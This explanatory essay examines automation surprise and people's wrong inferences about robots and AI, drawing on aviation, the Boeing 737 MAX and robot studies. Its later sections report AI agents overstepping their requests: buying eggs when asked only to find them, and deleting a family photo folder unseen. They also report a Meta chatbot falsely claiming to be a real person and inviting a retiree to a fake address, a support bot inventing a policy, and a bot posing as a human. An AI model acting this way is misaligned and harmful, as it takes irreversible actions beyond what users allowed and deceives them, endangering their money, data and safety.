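A passer-by has no training for meeting a robot and may have only a second or two to react. On 3 February 2026, a humanoid robot and an elderly spectator collided at a demonstration in the lobby of a Chengdu shopping mall, and both fell. Witnesses said the spectator had been trying to avoid the approaching robot, according to Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*, which draws on Chinese media reports. The spectator went to hospital, and the organisers stopped the show and withdrew the robot.

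If the witnesses are right, the evasive step contributed to the collision, but it may not have been a mistake. If the robot was heading for the place where the spectator stood, staying put would have been no better, and the robot would be the main cause. If it was going to pass by or stop, the harm came mainly from the spectator's reaction. Deciding between the two would require knowing the robot's planned path, and even the name of its manufacturer is not public. The spectator may also have moved deliberately, without being startled.

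Evasive steps are a particular problem for robots that try to predict where people will walk. A robot that swerves left to pass somebody may collide with them if they jump to the same side. The step itself can also hurt older people if they lose their balance.

Experiments on people near robots mostly measure arousal, which is easier to produce safely than a fall. Matsubara, Tamura and colleagues compared a robot that moved steadily with one that stopped and started. They recorded participants' emotions and bodily responses as they avoided collisions with the robot in virtual reality. The unpredictable movement was more unpleasant and more arousing, according to the team's university (Toyohashi University of Technology, 2026). The virtual space was simple and contained only one robot. The team plans to test corners, passages of varying width and places with several robots and pedestrians.

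The result is awkward for designers, because a cautious robot stops and starts when it is unsure where somebody will go. Each stop may lower the risk of a collision but make the person more tense. The woman in Macau was also frightened by a robot that had stopped.

Real robots also raise stress. In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024) measured heart activity and skin conductance in people who met four-legged robots, and asked them to rate their own stress. Stress was higher during the encounters than at rest, higher with several robots than with one, and higher when the robots were navigating than when they were searching. An unfamiliar dog might also have raised stress above the resting level, so that comparison shows little about robots in particular. The difference between navigating and searching is more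 useful because it shows that a robot's behaviour affects stress, as well as its presence.

### Reducing the risk

Pilots can train for surprise, with mixed results. Landman found that pilots who had practised varied, unannounced scenarios coped better with a new problem than pilots who had practised predictable scenarios. A four-step checklist for startled pilots improved their later planning but seemed to hinder their first reactions, partly because they used it too early. Passers-by will get no such training, so their safety has to depend mostly on how the robot behaves.

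A robot's distance and speed determine how long a person has to react. Someone who notices a robot one metre away, approaching at one metre per second, has one second. At four metres they have four seconds, and halving the robot's speed doubles either figure. Some physiological evidence also supports slowing down. Arai and colleagues found in 2010 that people had stronger skin responses when robots moved fast. Hanajima, Ohta and colleagues proposed that robots should slow down when very close to people, based on experiments on heart rate and skin responses.

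The slowing should be gradual and begin early. A robot that brakes hard at arm's length follows the rule but still produces the kind of abrupt change people find unpleasant. The evidence for gradual slowing is indirect, because the Toyohashi experiment compared steady movement with unpredictable movement, not gentle braking with hard braking.

A person can see a robot sooner when it approaches from the front than from behind. The experimental support for this is also indirect. Unhelkar and colleagues found in 2014 that people were more comfortable when a delivery robot approached at 45 degrees than at 90. That finding is about comfort, and the comparison doesn't include an approach from behind.

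The best evidence for early cues comes from Landman's study of pilots. When the pilots knew that a stall was coming, 16 of 20 began the recovery correctly, compared with 6 when they didn't. But in the first case they also knew roughly when it would happen and what to do about it, whereas a pedestrian learns much less from a beep. A warning also doesn't remove every instinctive reaction. All 20 pilots immediately tried to level the wings, against the procedure, whether or not they expected the stall.

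Added signals can also make matters worse. On Air France 447, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the second stall warning, and BEA thinks the noise may have kept the crew from recognising the stall warning at all. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a bird strike set off a false stall warning. The aircraft flew normally, but the warning startled the pilots, and their answers stayed slow while it continued. Similarly, Hanajima and colleagues found that a robot's motor noise tended to raise arousal, and that blocking out either the sound or the sight of the robot reduced it.

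This is a good argument against loud or continuous alarms, but a weaker one against signals in general. Lightning startled Chen's pilots too, but the effect soon passed, perhaps because the lightning was brief and the weather report had prepared them for it. A silent robot may keep people calmer at first, then startle them when they turn round and find it next to them. A quiet sound that begins at a distance and grows as the robot approaches should avoid the sudden onset that causes startle. It would work less well on a pavement with ten such robots, where people would soon learn to ignore the sound, as operators do with alarms that are usually false.

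## Automation surprise and confusion about what the system is doing

A person can go many minutes without noticing that they are wrong about what a machine is doing. The surprise comes later, when the machine acts, or fails to act, contrary to what they expected. Sarter, Woods and Billings, who studied airline pilots, called this automation surprise.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace automation surprises to a mismatch between what the crew expects the system to do and what it is set to do, which begins well before anyone notices. A pilot may have entered something wrong, or the system may have changed its own settings in response to its sensors. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off or passes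 the point where it should have started to descend. By then there may be too little time to recover.

One common trigger is a mode error, in which a user takes an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example. A mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the current mode and a device that treats the same input differently in different modes, so Woods and Sarter regard it as a breakdown between user and device. On simple devices such as early word processors, a mode error could cause trouble only if the user did something. Newer systems can change mode by themselves, so trouble can also arise when the user does nothing.

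Automation surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts on its own, without an instruction immediately beforehand.
- There are gaps in the user's mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works and what it will do next.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it is about to do.

The combination matters because good feedback can make up for a poor mental model, and vice versa. A pilot can notice an unexpected mode change if the display is clear, and one who expects the change will know when to check a poor display. When the feedback and the mental model are both poor, the change goes unnoticed. Weak feedback also keeps the mental model from improving, because users don't see the mistakes they could learn from.

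Feedback can be weak even when all the information is on the screen. The cockpits that Woods and Sarter studied showed the active mode as a short abbreviation on a crowded display. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it."

### Gaps in what pilots knew

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, looked for such gaps in 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 on regular services and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six had nearly finished training for that aircraft. Each pilot flew a 60-minute simulator scenario while an instructor played the co-pilot and air traffic control. The tasks and failures tested whether pilots knew what the flight management system was doing. This computer can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing.

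Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the thrust levers forward to take-off power. If the pilot pulls the levers back without switching off the automatic throttle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out switching it off. When the researchers asked about that step directly, three of the 16 realised they had missed it, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. Of the four who answered correctly, one thought the step was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

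The three who corrected themselves had what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, which a person can recite but doesn't apply when needed. Other pilots had misconceptions. Only three of the 20 could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode, and seven could name none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. Eight switched the mode on without first selecting a lower altitude, then were surprised when the aircraft didn't start to descend.

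Sarter and Woods also switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft to the runway. Its indicator vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some took several minutes to notice. They conclude that removing something from a display may be a poor way to indicate a fault.

Experience helped with some of these problems. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and forgot to activate the mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge, and some were unaware of them. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Pilots can manage for years with a few methods they know well, because the situations that would expose the gaps are rare.

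The study overstates how often pilots would struggle on an ordinary flight. Fewer than six had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The difficult cases were mostly rare events, and the pilots described how they would handle the aborted take-off rather than carrying it out. The results show that even experienced pilots have these gaps, but not how often the gaps lead to danger.

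### Finding the input at which belief and machine part

A mental model can be simpler than the machine and still be good enough. An invented autopilot with three modes illustrates when it isn't. In *guarded descent*, the autopilot flies down to a target altitude and stays within the limits in the flight plan. In *level-off*, which starts automatically within 200 feet of the target, it flattens the descent. In *open descent*, it sets the engines to idle and does not apply those limits. The pilot has one knob. Turning it selects a lower altitude, and pulling it requests open descent.

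| Current mode | Aircraft comes within 200 feet of target | Pilot turns knob to a lower altitude | Pilot pulls knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded descent | Level-off | Guarded descent | Open descent |
| Level-off | Level-off | **Open descent** | Open descent |
| Open descent | Open descent | Open descent | Open descent |

The pilot believes that there are only two modes, guarded and open, and that only pulling the knob leads from the first to the second. To this pilot, levelling off is just the way a guarded descent ends. Suppose the pilot now decides to go lower just as the aircraft nears its target:

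| Event | Machine's mode | Mode the pilot believes it is in |
|---|---|---|
| Descent begins | Guarded descent | Guarded descent |
| Aircraft comes within 200 feet of target | Level-off | Guarded descent |
| Pilot turns knob to a lower altitude | Open descent | Guarded descent |

The second row is harmless by itself, because the aircraft levels off as the pilot expects. But when the pilot turns the knob, expecting another guarded descent, the engines go to idle and the limits no longer apply.

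This gives a general rule for when a user can safely treat two modes as one. Let *label*(*m*) be the user's name for machine mode *m*, and *next*(*m*, *x*) the mode that follows when input *x* occurs. The simpler model works if, for every input *x*:

whenever *label*(*m*₁) = *label*(*m*₂), then *label*(*next*(*m*₁, *x*)) = *label*(*next*(*m*₂, *x*))

Guarded descent and level-off have the same label, but turning the knob in one leads to guarded descent, and turning it in the other leads to open descent. To the pilot, the same action in the same situation has two different results. No amount of practice with the two-mode model will let the pilot predict which will occur.

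The example simplifies a real accident in 1990, when an airliner descended too steeply and crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods explain that selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target put it into open descent. They infer that the pilot didn't realise how close the aircraft was to that target, and so had no reason to watch for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, with the engines at idle.

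The engineer Asaf Degani has worked on finding such points before an aircraft flies. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, explains the method of writing down the machine's behaviour and the user's model in the same formal terms and looking for conflicts. For the small autopilot, a program could start the machine and the pilot's model in guarded descent and try every input. It would record each pair of actual and believed modes it reached, then repeat the process from each new pair until no more appeared. With three modes and two beliefs, there are at most six pairs. A pair such as "open descent, believed guarded" marks a possible surprise. The same comparison can reveal actions that the user wrongly thinks are available, such as pressing the approach button again to cancel the approach.

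Designers can then choose a remedy and repeat the comparison. If turning the knob during level-off led back to guarded descent, the two-mode model would match the system's behaviour. A clear signal or better training could also help, but the pilot would have to notice the signal or remember the training at a busy moment.

The method has two main difficulties. It requires a written description of what users believe, but beliefs differ between people, fade with time and become less reliable under stress. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since ten subsystems with four modes each already have more than a million, without counting the user's beliefs.

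### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which followed a fixed rule and involved no AI. It activated when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS then moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started it again five seconds later.

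Barshi and colleagues applied Degani's approach to this system and found the same kind of conflict as in the small autopilot. If the autopilot wrongly moves the stabiliser nose-down, the pilot can stop it by pulling back on the control column, which trips a switch under the floor. MCAS was designed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing had the switch disabled whenever MCAS was active. A pilot who sees the stabiliser moving may not know which system is moving it, so can't tell whether pulling back will stop it. The pilots of the first aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, didn't know MCAS existed.

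The design passed its safety assessment partly because Boeing expected pilots to deal with such a failure. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four of the assumptions:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted command from a system and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
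- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve any increased force on the controls.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed these assumptions. Based on them, Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A hazard's class determines how strict the design requirements are.

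Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose drop, but Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The real crews therefore had to recognise several problems rather than one, and the first ones they met suggested a stall or unreliable airspeed.

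The NTSB compared the assumptions with three flights on which MCAS activated wrongly:

| Flight | Difference between left and right sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Lion Air aircraft, on its previous flight | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, then switched off the trim motor. Switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good | Landed safely |
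| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then apparently switched off the trim motor and later switched it on again | Crashed, 157 dead |

The crews did some of what Boeing had assumed. Lion Air's captain repeatedly relieved the force on the controls, which kept the aircraft flying, but the crew never carried out the runaway stabiliser procedure. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a runaway from continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped when the captain used the trim switches. According to Barshi and colleagues, he handed over control after 21 activations without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived. The Ethiopian crew apparently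 took the key step of switching off the trim motor, but the aircraft still needed a constant pull on the column to stay level.

The Lion Air crash passes the replacement test only formally. Another crew had landed the same aircraft with the same fault, but they needed several attempts, and the test's informed person has to know how the system tends to fail. Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots. The main cause was the repeated commands based on one bad sensor, and Boeing had relied too heavily on the pilots' response as a safeguard. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, emphasised that the board's report does not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

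Woods and Sarter would object to picking a main cause. They argue that accidents always have several contributors, each necessary but not sufficient alone, and that shifting blame from pilots to designers makes no progress. This is a fair warning against stopping at the first cause found, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which change to require first. Here, a change to MCAS would have protected every crew, whatever its training.

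The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond promptly and correctly. It also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions and tools that show pilots which action is most urgent. The first of these applies well beyond aviation, and a company that relies on users to review an AI's output should test whether they do so when the output is wrong and other things are going wrong too.

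### Surprise and regret with software agents

Software agents often meet all three conditions for automation surprise. They can act for long stretches without an instruction, much of their work happens out of sight, and many users have little experience of delegating to them. Degani's comparison is harder to apply because an agent built on a language model has no short list of modes. Its permissions are easier to describe, so designers could at least compare what users believe the agent may read, delete, buy or send with what its permissions actually allow.

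Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, argue that users of such agents also experience "delegation regret". The user understands what the agent did and thinks it did the job competently, but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. In their study, 20 computer science undergraduates carried out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each task they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. The averages for three of the seven ratings were:

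| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check coursework before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students rated the email as adequate, but they strongly wanted the agent to ask before sending it. All 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. Students wanted approval least for the coursework check, even though its stakes were higher, so high stakes alone don't explain this. In the coursework check, the agent only gave advice, which students could check before they submitted anything.

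The evidence that participants wanted to approve emails is stronger than the evidence for regret. Participants didn't rate regret on a scale, and Pochampally and colleagues inferred it from written comments and the approval ratings. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, so the email's quality may explain part of the low trust. All participants did the tasks in the same order, and the version of the agent they used sent emails without showing them first. But participants knew that the email went to a test account, and they might have been even more cautious if it had gone to a real professor.

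The agent also may not have exceeded its instructions, because the task was to send the email. One student wanted a safeguard "even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written". This student wanted a second chance to decide, which is reasonable because a sent email can't be taken back.

Some students may also have expected the agent to pause and show them a draft. If so, this was automation surprise in Sarter, Woods and Billings' sense, because the system acted contrary to their expectation. Pochampally and colleagues separate the two concepts by treating automation surprise more narrowly, as confusion about what a system did or why. The two are easiest to tell apart when a user knew that the agent would send the email at once and still regretted it. It isn't clear from the study how many participants were in that position. Participants' average rating of how well they understood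 beforehand what the agent would do was lowest for the email task, at 3.20, but the differences between tasks were not statistically significant.

The schedule task produced a clearer case of surprise. Eight of the 20 students mentioned being surprised that the agent wrote a file to their folder as well as replying in the chat. The schedule was useful and the extra file did no damage, but these students seem to have expected the agent only to answer them, not to take actions such as creating files.

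These problems need different remedies. A log of the agent's actions would have helped the students who didn't know about the file, but those who regretted the email needed a preview or a request for permission, because a log would only have recorded that the email was gone. However, people may stop reading such requests carefully if they get too many.

### Lost photos and unrequested eggs

Two incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection were more serious than a stray file. In the first, a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card. In the second, someone asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of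 family photographs disappeared.

The egg purchase was a system fault. The journalist asked for information, and the agent bought eggs. It would have done the same for an informed and attentive person who made the same request. An informed user might still give the agent access to a payment card, because they may want it to buy things on some occasions and only search on others. "Find" is a clear enough instruction to search. The journalist's surprise resulted from the fault and did not cause the purchase.

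The photo loss is less clear, because "clean up" can mean sorting files into folders or deleting the unwanted ones. If the user meant only sorting, they may have misjudged what the request allowed. That would be a gap in their mental model, and a more precise instruction might have prevented the loss. But even a request to delete clutter doesn't normally cover family photographs, so the system was still wrong to choose that folder. It then gave the user too little feedback to catch the mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore class the case as limited visibility, and the egg purchase as a boundary violation.

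Even an attentive user could not have stopped deletions they couldn't see. Only earlier action would have helped, such as making a backup or keeping the photographs out of the agent's reach. If the agent had instead listed the folder for deletion and the user had approved the list without reading it, the harm would have come largely through the user's response, although the agent would still have proposed the wrong folder.

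In both incidents, the user noticed a problem only after the agent had acted. A pilot who sees the aircraft fly through its target altitude may still have time to correct it, but someone who notices a missing folder can only hope to recover it. Agents therefore have to give feedback before they act. For cockpits, Woods and Sarter recommended displays that show what the automation will do next and let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance. They also warned against signalling every action, since a sound each time the trim moved would distract the crew. Similarly, a user shown a list of 4,000 files to be deleted could easily miss the one folder that mattered. It would be more useful to group the files and put anything irreplaceable, such as photographs without a backup, at the top.

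## Wrong inferences about what an AI intends or is

The woman in Macau, if the press account is right, saw the robot clearly but mistook its purpose. People usually infer a purpose by asking which goal would make an action sensible. Somebody who stands at a front door patting their pockets is probably looking for keys. People can make such inferences about strangers because humans are similar enough that experience with some of them carries over to others, but that experience may not carry over to a machine.

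### Sound reasoning from wrong expectations

Bayes' rule describes this kind of inference:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(action | goal) is how likely the action would be if that were the goal. P(action) is the probability of the action across all possible goals. Robot designers often derive P(action | goal) from how efficient the action would be for reaching each goal, but an invented example can assume the numbers.

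A self-driving car slows down near a crossing. Cars that are going to yield slow down here with probability 0.9, and other cars do so with probability 0.5, perhaps because of a bend. A pedestrian has learned from human drivers to expect a car to yield with probability 0.9, but this car yields with probability only 0.6.

| | With the pedestrian's expectation | With the car's true rate |
|---|---|---|
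| Probability of yielding, before the car slows | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Yields and slows | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Doesn't yield but slows | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Probability of yielding, given that the car slows | 0.81 / 0.86 = 94% | 0.54 / 0.74 = 73% |

The pedestrian's logic is sound, but they put the chance that the car drives on at 6 per cent when it is 27 per cent. If they step out only when at least 90 per cent sure that the car will yield, they would step out here, but they would wait if they knew how often these cars yield. An accident would therefore pass the replacement test.

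The pedestrian may also be wrong about what slowing means. If the car slows for anything it can't identify, it might slow 80 per cent of the time even when it isn't going to yield. The chance that a slowing car will yield is then 63 per cent.

Clearer behaviour reduces the effect of a wrong expectation. Suppose that, among cars that slow down, those that are going to yield are twenty times as likely to stop completely as those that are not. Once the car has stopped, both estimates in the table rise above 98 per cent.

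Experience corrects the expectation only if people treat the machine as something new. A pedestrian might remember 1,000 crossings, with the car yielding at 900 of them, and then meet ten self-driving cars, of which six yield. Counting these as ordinary cars lowers the pedestrian's estimate of how often cars yield only from 90 to 89.7 per cent, whereas counting them separately gives an estimate of 60 per cent for self-driving cars.

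People can be more likely to read an ironic reply as a misunderstanding when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) had 59 Mandarin speakers read short dialogues. In one, a speaker reports eating fried chicken all day and the other replies, "You ate so healthily!" All participants saw the same replies, but 30 believed that a person had written them and 29 believed that an AI companion had. Those who believed a person had written them classed 842 of the ironic replies as irony and 177 as misunderstandings, while those who believed an AI had written them classed 634 as irony and 455 as misunderstandings.

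The researchers had written these replies to be ironic, so the second group more often missed an intended joke. Their expectation was still reasonable, since language models do misunderstand people. People can see too little intention in a machine's behaviour as well as too much. The participants were young and the AI companion was fictional, so the size of the effect may differ for a chatbot that people use every day.

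Expectations also affect what people see in a robot's face. In experiments described in Science of Intelligence's *Friendly or hostile?*, people who heard that a robot had behaved helpfully or harmfully quickly began to see matching mental states and emotions in its face, even though the face had not changed.

### Why people see human motives in machines

Anthropomorphism is attributing human-like properties, such as emotions and intentions, to things that aren't human. It takes very little to trigger. In their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) cite Heider and Simmel's classic animation of moving triangles and circles, which viewers described as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

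One explanation, from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that evolution favoured people who detected agents too readily. Running from a bush that moved in the wind wastes little energy, while ignoring a predator behind it can be fatal. This better explains why people *act* as though something might be after them than why they *believe* it. Bayes' rule doesn't include the harm an error would do, so somebody could think a predator unlikely and still sensibly run.

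For chatbots, a simpler explanation is habit. Until recently, only people could keep up a varied conversation, so fluent language was excellent evidence of a person. It is now very weak evidence, but people still react to it as they always have. Users credited even ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed simple rules, with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent this. The irony experiment partly supports them, because participants who knew about the AI still read more than half of its incongruous replies as deliberate irony.

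Anthropomorphism can lead people to attribute the wrong goal to a system, read a motive into a malfunction, or misidentify who or what is speaking.

### The wrong goal

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a program learning to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid with holes in the ice. At least one of them inferred that the program aimed to reach the exit "as safely as possible". But its reward did not include safety. It learned to avoid the holes because falling into one ended the attempt before it reached the exit.

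A program whose goal includes safety and one whose only goal is to reach the exit behave alike as long as the best route is also safe. Their actions are then equally likely under either goal, so observers who apply Bayes' rule still favour whichever goal they thought more likely beforehand. More observations of this kind don't help. A warehouse robot that keeps clear of people only because collisions cause delays might look considerate until passing dangerously close to someone would save time.

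The study can't show how common such errors are. It was small, the program appeared as an elf, and one question was, "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?" A second study with 34 people used a plain robot icon, but the researchers explained the reward beforehand and still asked what goals the robot had.

These errors matter most when the person making them is also training the AI. Hilpert and colleagues cite earlier work in which people training a learning program used rewards to communicate with it, as they might with a child. But the program only learns to collect rewards, so rewarding each step in the right direction can teach it to step back and forth for more.

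### A motive read into a malfunction

When a machine misbehaves, people can conclude that something went wrong or that the machine meant to do it. In summer 2026, news reports said that people become more suspicious of mistakes by expressive robots than of the same mistakes by neutral ones. The reports were based on Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues' *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026), in which 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with the humanoid robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script.

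Half the men met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made sounds such as "uh-huh". For the others it stayed still. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure:

1. The robot and the participant chatted for four minutes about a subject such as travel or music.
2. The participant chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for a different one.
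3. The participant ranked five paintings, heard the robot's criticism and could change the ranking.

Each man did this three times. The robot behaved well in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked him to repeat himself. The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked about trust and rapport, and counted how often he changed a decision to match the robot's advice.

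Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that people trusted both versions of a Pepper robot less after it made errors, and that the robot's influence score fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Only the expressive version's errors raised activity in two brain regions, one that monitors uncertainty and broken norms and one that people use to infer intentions. Oxytocin, which people usually associate with bonding, rose with both versions, but men with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less after its errors.

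Accounts of the study's main result differ. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel reports that trust fell sharply with both robots, but that the loss affected people's decisions only with the expressive one. The researchers' own article for general readers, IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, says that errors reduced both robots' influence and people's trust in them, and that expressiveness changed how the brain handled the errors. The evidence that errors reduce trust is therefore much stronger than the evidence that expressiveness makes the loss worse.

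The evidence that the men read a *motive* into the errors is weaker still. Activity in a brain region used to infer intentions doesn't show which intention the men inferred, if any. The link from brain activity to oxytocin to trust comes from exploratory analyses. In the main procedure, the errors always came last, when participants may have been tired, although further analyses with a varied order found small effects in the same direction. Interrupting somebody is also rude in itself, so another kind of error, such as a failing motor, might have produced a different result.

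Two older studies had opposing results. In *The Emotional Dilemma* (Becker, Rueda and colleagues, 2023), people played a game in which they entrusted coins to a robot. A robot that showed emotions made them more anxious than a neutral one, and they trusted it less. But in *Believing in BERT* (2016), 15 of 21 people preferred an expressive robot to a more efficient one that made fewer errors, even though working with the expressive robot took 50 per cent longer. BERT dropped an egg and its face showed a reaction, which may have made the error look like an accident, whereas Pepper's gestures didn't explain why it kept interrupting. People can also prefer a robot without trusting its advice.

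Losing trust in a robot that gives illogical advice isn't harmful in itself, and may make people's trust better calibrated. It would be harmful if people kept rejecting the robot's advice after it had recovered, or grew wary of functions that had never failed. The study didn't test for either. The researchers next want to find out whether a robot can repair trust by admitting an error or apologising. An apology could restore trust that the robot doesn't deserve, so the fault should be repaired too.

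### Mistakes about who or what is speaking

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had had a stroke some years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. One evening in March 2025 he set off for New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona he knew from Facebook Messenger. On the way to the train he fell in the dark and injured his head and neck, and he died after three days on life support. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the events from interviews and the chat transcript.

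Wongbandue had doubts and repeatedly asked the chatbot whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address, a flat number and a door code. All of this was false. He inferred that a woman was waiting for him at that address, which went little further than what the chatbot had told him.

The other signals conflicted. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, but a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to its picture.

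Asking whether the chatbot was a real person was a sensible way to resolve the doubt, but the value of the answer depended on what chatbots were allowed to claim. Suppose a person is 50 per cent sure that they are talking to a human, and that a human would always answer yes. If one chatbot in a hundred would falsely answer yes, a yes should make the person 99 per cent sure. If eight in ten would, it should make them only 56 per cent sure. Meta's internal standards, which few users could have known about, placed no restriction on its chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet, so a yes from one of them was closer to worthless.

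Wongbandue's impairment probably mattered too, and another person might have been suspicious of the address "123 Main Street". That doesn't make the false statement less important, because any chatbot offered to the general public will have confused users. His daughter thought he probably wouldn't have gone if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. Horwitz notes that New York requires chatbots to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. This chat had a notice at the start, but a ban on claiming to be human would have dealt more directly with the answer that convinced him.

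In April 2025, customers of the coding tool Cursor asked support why switching between devices logged them out. A reply from "Sam" called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature", according to eWeek. The policy was invented, and *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that no human was behind the email. Customers who believed the reply made two separate inferences, that the policy was real and that a person had written to them.

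Sam's name made it easy for customers to mistake the program for a person, but the harm came from their belief that the email stated company policy. That belief would have been reasonable even if they had known Sam was a program, because companies do use automated systems to announce their rules. If a human employee had made up the policy, customers would have had equally good reason to believe it and would still have been wrong.

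Cursor's remedy therefore solves only part of the problem. Its co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company now labels AI-written support replies, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company also fixed the software bug that had caused the logouts on slow connections. With a label, customers know that an AI wrote the reply and may be more careful, but they still can't tell whether a policy is real. They could find out from a link to the published terms, provided that somebody checks the reply against them.

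A system can also mislead people about its identity without making any claim about it. Wang and colleagues describe a bot built on the language model GPT-3 that answered questions on Reddit for about a week. It posted hundreds of comments, some about suicide, and readers assumed a person had written them because people write most posts there. An engineer who had not talked to the bot eventually identified the account.

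### Is it useful to say that an AI wants something?

Describing machines in terms of goals and beliefs can lead to these errors, but it may still be useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such descriptions are often the best way to predict what a system will do. His approach, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat the system as if it had beliefs and desires, then work out what it should do given those.

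Assuming that a program has goals can help people predict what it will do. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its code, but a moderately good player who assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules can predict that it will take an undefended queen. The player doesn't need a view about whether the program is conscious, and the same prediction holds for programs with entirely different code. A pedestrian with two seconds to judge what a car will do has no better method.

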